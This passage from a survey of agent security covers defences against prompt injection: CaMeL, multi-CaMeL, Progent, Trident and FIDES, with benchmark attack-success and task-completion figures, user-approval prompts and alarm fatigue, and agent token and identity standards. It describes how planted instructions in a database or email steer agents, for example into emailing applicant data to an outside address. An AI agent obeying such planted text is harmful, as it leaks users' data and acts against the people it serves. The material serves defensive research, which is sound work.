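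These protections can fail when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, with no additional security policies, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The orchestrator's program copied the database text into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model included the email in its plan. The finance agent is vulnerable in the same way when the orchestrator forwards a supplier's words.

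Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output. The other carries data that the receiving agent's planning model can't see. They tested it with five models on 949 attacks each:

| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

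Running CaMeL in each agent also reduced the share of tasks completed. On 112 tasks from a benchmark on managing industrial equipment, that share fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

CaMeL can't check whether data is suitable for the task. In several failed runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested equipment or dates, so it returned data for something similar, and the program continued. A summary of April's invoices could give Alice March's totals without violating any policy.

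### Progent and changes to the policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a list of rules without changing the agent's design. A rule allows or forbids a tool call when its arguments meet certain conditions. For example, a rule can allow an email if the recipient is Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose changes as tool results arrive. Since planted text could influence these proposals, ordinary software compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

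A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval by a person or under a predefined rule. This applies the attenuation rule to one agent over time. If the finance agent learns that all the invoices are from March, Progent can immediately restrict it to March's ledger, but adding the supplier as an email recipient would require approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without it and 1.0 per cent with it, even though the experimenters approved every proposed expansion. Careful human review reduced the attack success rate to zero. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, and only 6 per cent of policy updates needed approval. Progent also stopped over 95 per cent of otherwise successful attacks on a system with a coordinator and six specialist agents, using one policy for all of them. But an attacker who took over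 the report agent could still read Alice's inbox, as with MasDrift's single policy.

Progent's rules check a payee's account number but do not track its source, whereas CaMeL can refuse a payment because the number came from an invoice. Progent also cannot stop planted text from steering an agent towards one of several permitted choices, such as a particular hotel, or from changing only the agent's written answer.

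### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Fixed permissions work best when the user's request makes clear what the agent has to do. Suppose Alice instead asks her agent to do whatever a caterer requests in an email. The email might contain an invoice, a question about dates and a request for the number of guests. Nobody can write the right program or list of permissions before reading it.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks that require an agent to revise its plan. Each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, completed between 10 and 60 per cent of the tasks with no defence. They completed between 3 and 25 per cent with Progent, and none with CaMeL. Progent's mistakes about which tools to allow accumulated until it blocked almost every useful one.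 *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar result on these tasks: GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.7 and 36.7 per cent without a defence, and less than 7 per cent with Progent.

These tasks are an extreme case because all of them require replanning. Li and colleagues count only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, so fixed plans probably perform better on that benchmark than they would in open-ended work. Stronger models cope better with CaMeL's restrictions, but no model can base its plan on the contents of an email it hasn't read.

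Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore planted instructions, had the best balance on AgentDyn between completing tasks and resisting attacks, with no checks outside the model. Under attack, it completed 53.4 per cent of tasks, and 9.0 per cent of attacks succeeded, which is far too many for payments. The result is still good evidence that some decisions need a model to read the context. "Please log in first" is probably genuine on a checkout page but suspicious in a customer's review, and a list of permitted tools can't distinguish the two.

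*Trident* (2026) describes a system that tries to combine a model's reading of context with firm limits. It uses three models:

- The planner chooses actions but never sees untrusted text.
- The reader sees that text but has no permissions. It can answer the planner's questions only from a fixed set of options, such as yes or no, or return a sealed value that the planner can pass on without reading.
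- The policy writer sees only trusted inputs, such as the user's request.

An administrator's root policy limits everything these models do. In the paper's version of the caterer example, this policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to suppliers on file. The email can influence which of those suppliers the agent pays, but it can't provide a new account number. A user can approve exceptions to a task's policy, but not to the root policy.

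Trident's designers tested it on 45 tasks, almost all of which left part of the plan to untrusted content. They also tested FIDES, which labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. These are the shares of tasks completed while under attack:

| Defence | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 58.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| Progent, all requests approved | 35.4% | 55.7% |
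| FIDES, all requests approved | 36.6% | 75.2% |
| Trident, all requests approved | 54.2% | 64.4% |

The comparison may favour Trident because its designers also wrote this benchmark and ran CaMeL and Progent with policies written for AgentDojo. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Trident cost about ten times as much per run as an agent with no defence.

The reader's answers still give an attacker some influence. If the planner receives b bits that an attacker can affect, and all other inputs are held fixed, the attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action. A run with 19 bits from answers and 5 from error messages, the low end of the typical range, would allow up to about 17 million. The root policy is a more useful safeguard than the limit on bits because it applies to all of them.

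### Asking the user

When a permission is missing, all these designs except CaMeL can ask the user. In Trident's tests, Trident made about one request per attacked run, while Progent made between 1.2 and 3.3. If the user approved every request, between 7.0 and 41.8 per cent of attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model, because planted text could lead the policy writer to propose wider permissions. At most 4.8 per cent of attacks on Trident succeeded.

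No attack on Trident succeeded in these tests when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Real users are unlikely to be so careful. Only 5.7 to 8.8 per cent of Trident's requests showed such an action, so a user would see between 11 and 18 requests for each dangerous one and could easily get used to approving them. Tomašev and colleagues call this alarm fatigue. They suggest letting routine actions through without interruption and requiring more thought, such as a written justification, when the system is uncertain.

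A trust score could help here, for example through the ratio of trust to risk described earlier, as long as it is used only to decide when to ask about actions the grant already allows. The risk of the action should count for more than the agent's record, since a good record doesn't protect against planted text.

### Current practice

Developers can add Progent to common toolkits with a few lines of code, but the toolkits and protocols provide only parts of the combined design. Dantuluri and Sundi examined the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, under which each token works only at the server it was issued for, lasts a short time, and is checked outside the client's model. If the finance agent used such a token, the ledger's server could confirm that it was valid there. But besides lacking attenuation, the rules provide no way to trace authority through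 several agents, so the server couldn't tell whether the request was within Alice's grant to the orchestrator.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker to fill these gaps. It issues a new, narrower token at each hop and ties it to the receiving agent's identity. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in a test and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision. A stolen token still worked if the thief could also impersonate the agent it belonged to, so the design depends on reliable agent identities.

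Standards bodies are now working on such identities. On 27 October 2026 the US standards agency NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the second post in a blog series on identity, authentication and authorization for agents.

The IETF discussed the subject at its November meeting in San Francisco. According to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), it came up in the working groups on OAuth and on workload identity (how running programs identify themselves), and in an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents. The individual drafts on chain formats described earlier are therefore part of a wider discussion.

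One basic question was whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If Alice and Ben each use a copy of the same finance agent, a grant addressed to the software could let Ben's copy use Alice's permissions.

More precise identifiers can also expose more about the user. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. The airline doesn't need to know all of that to sell her a ticket. It may not need to know who authorised the agent either, as long as it can confirm that the agent has the authority to buy.
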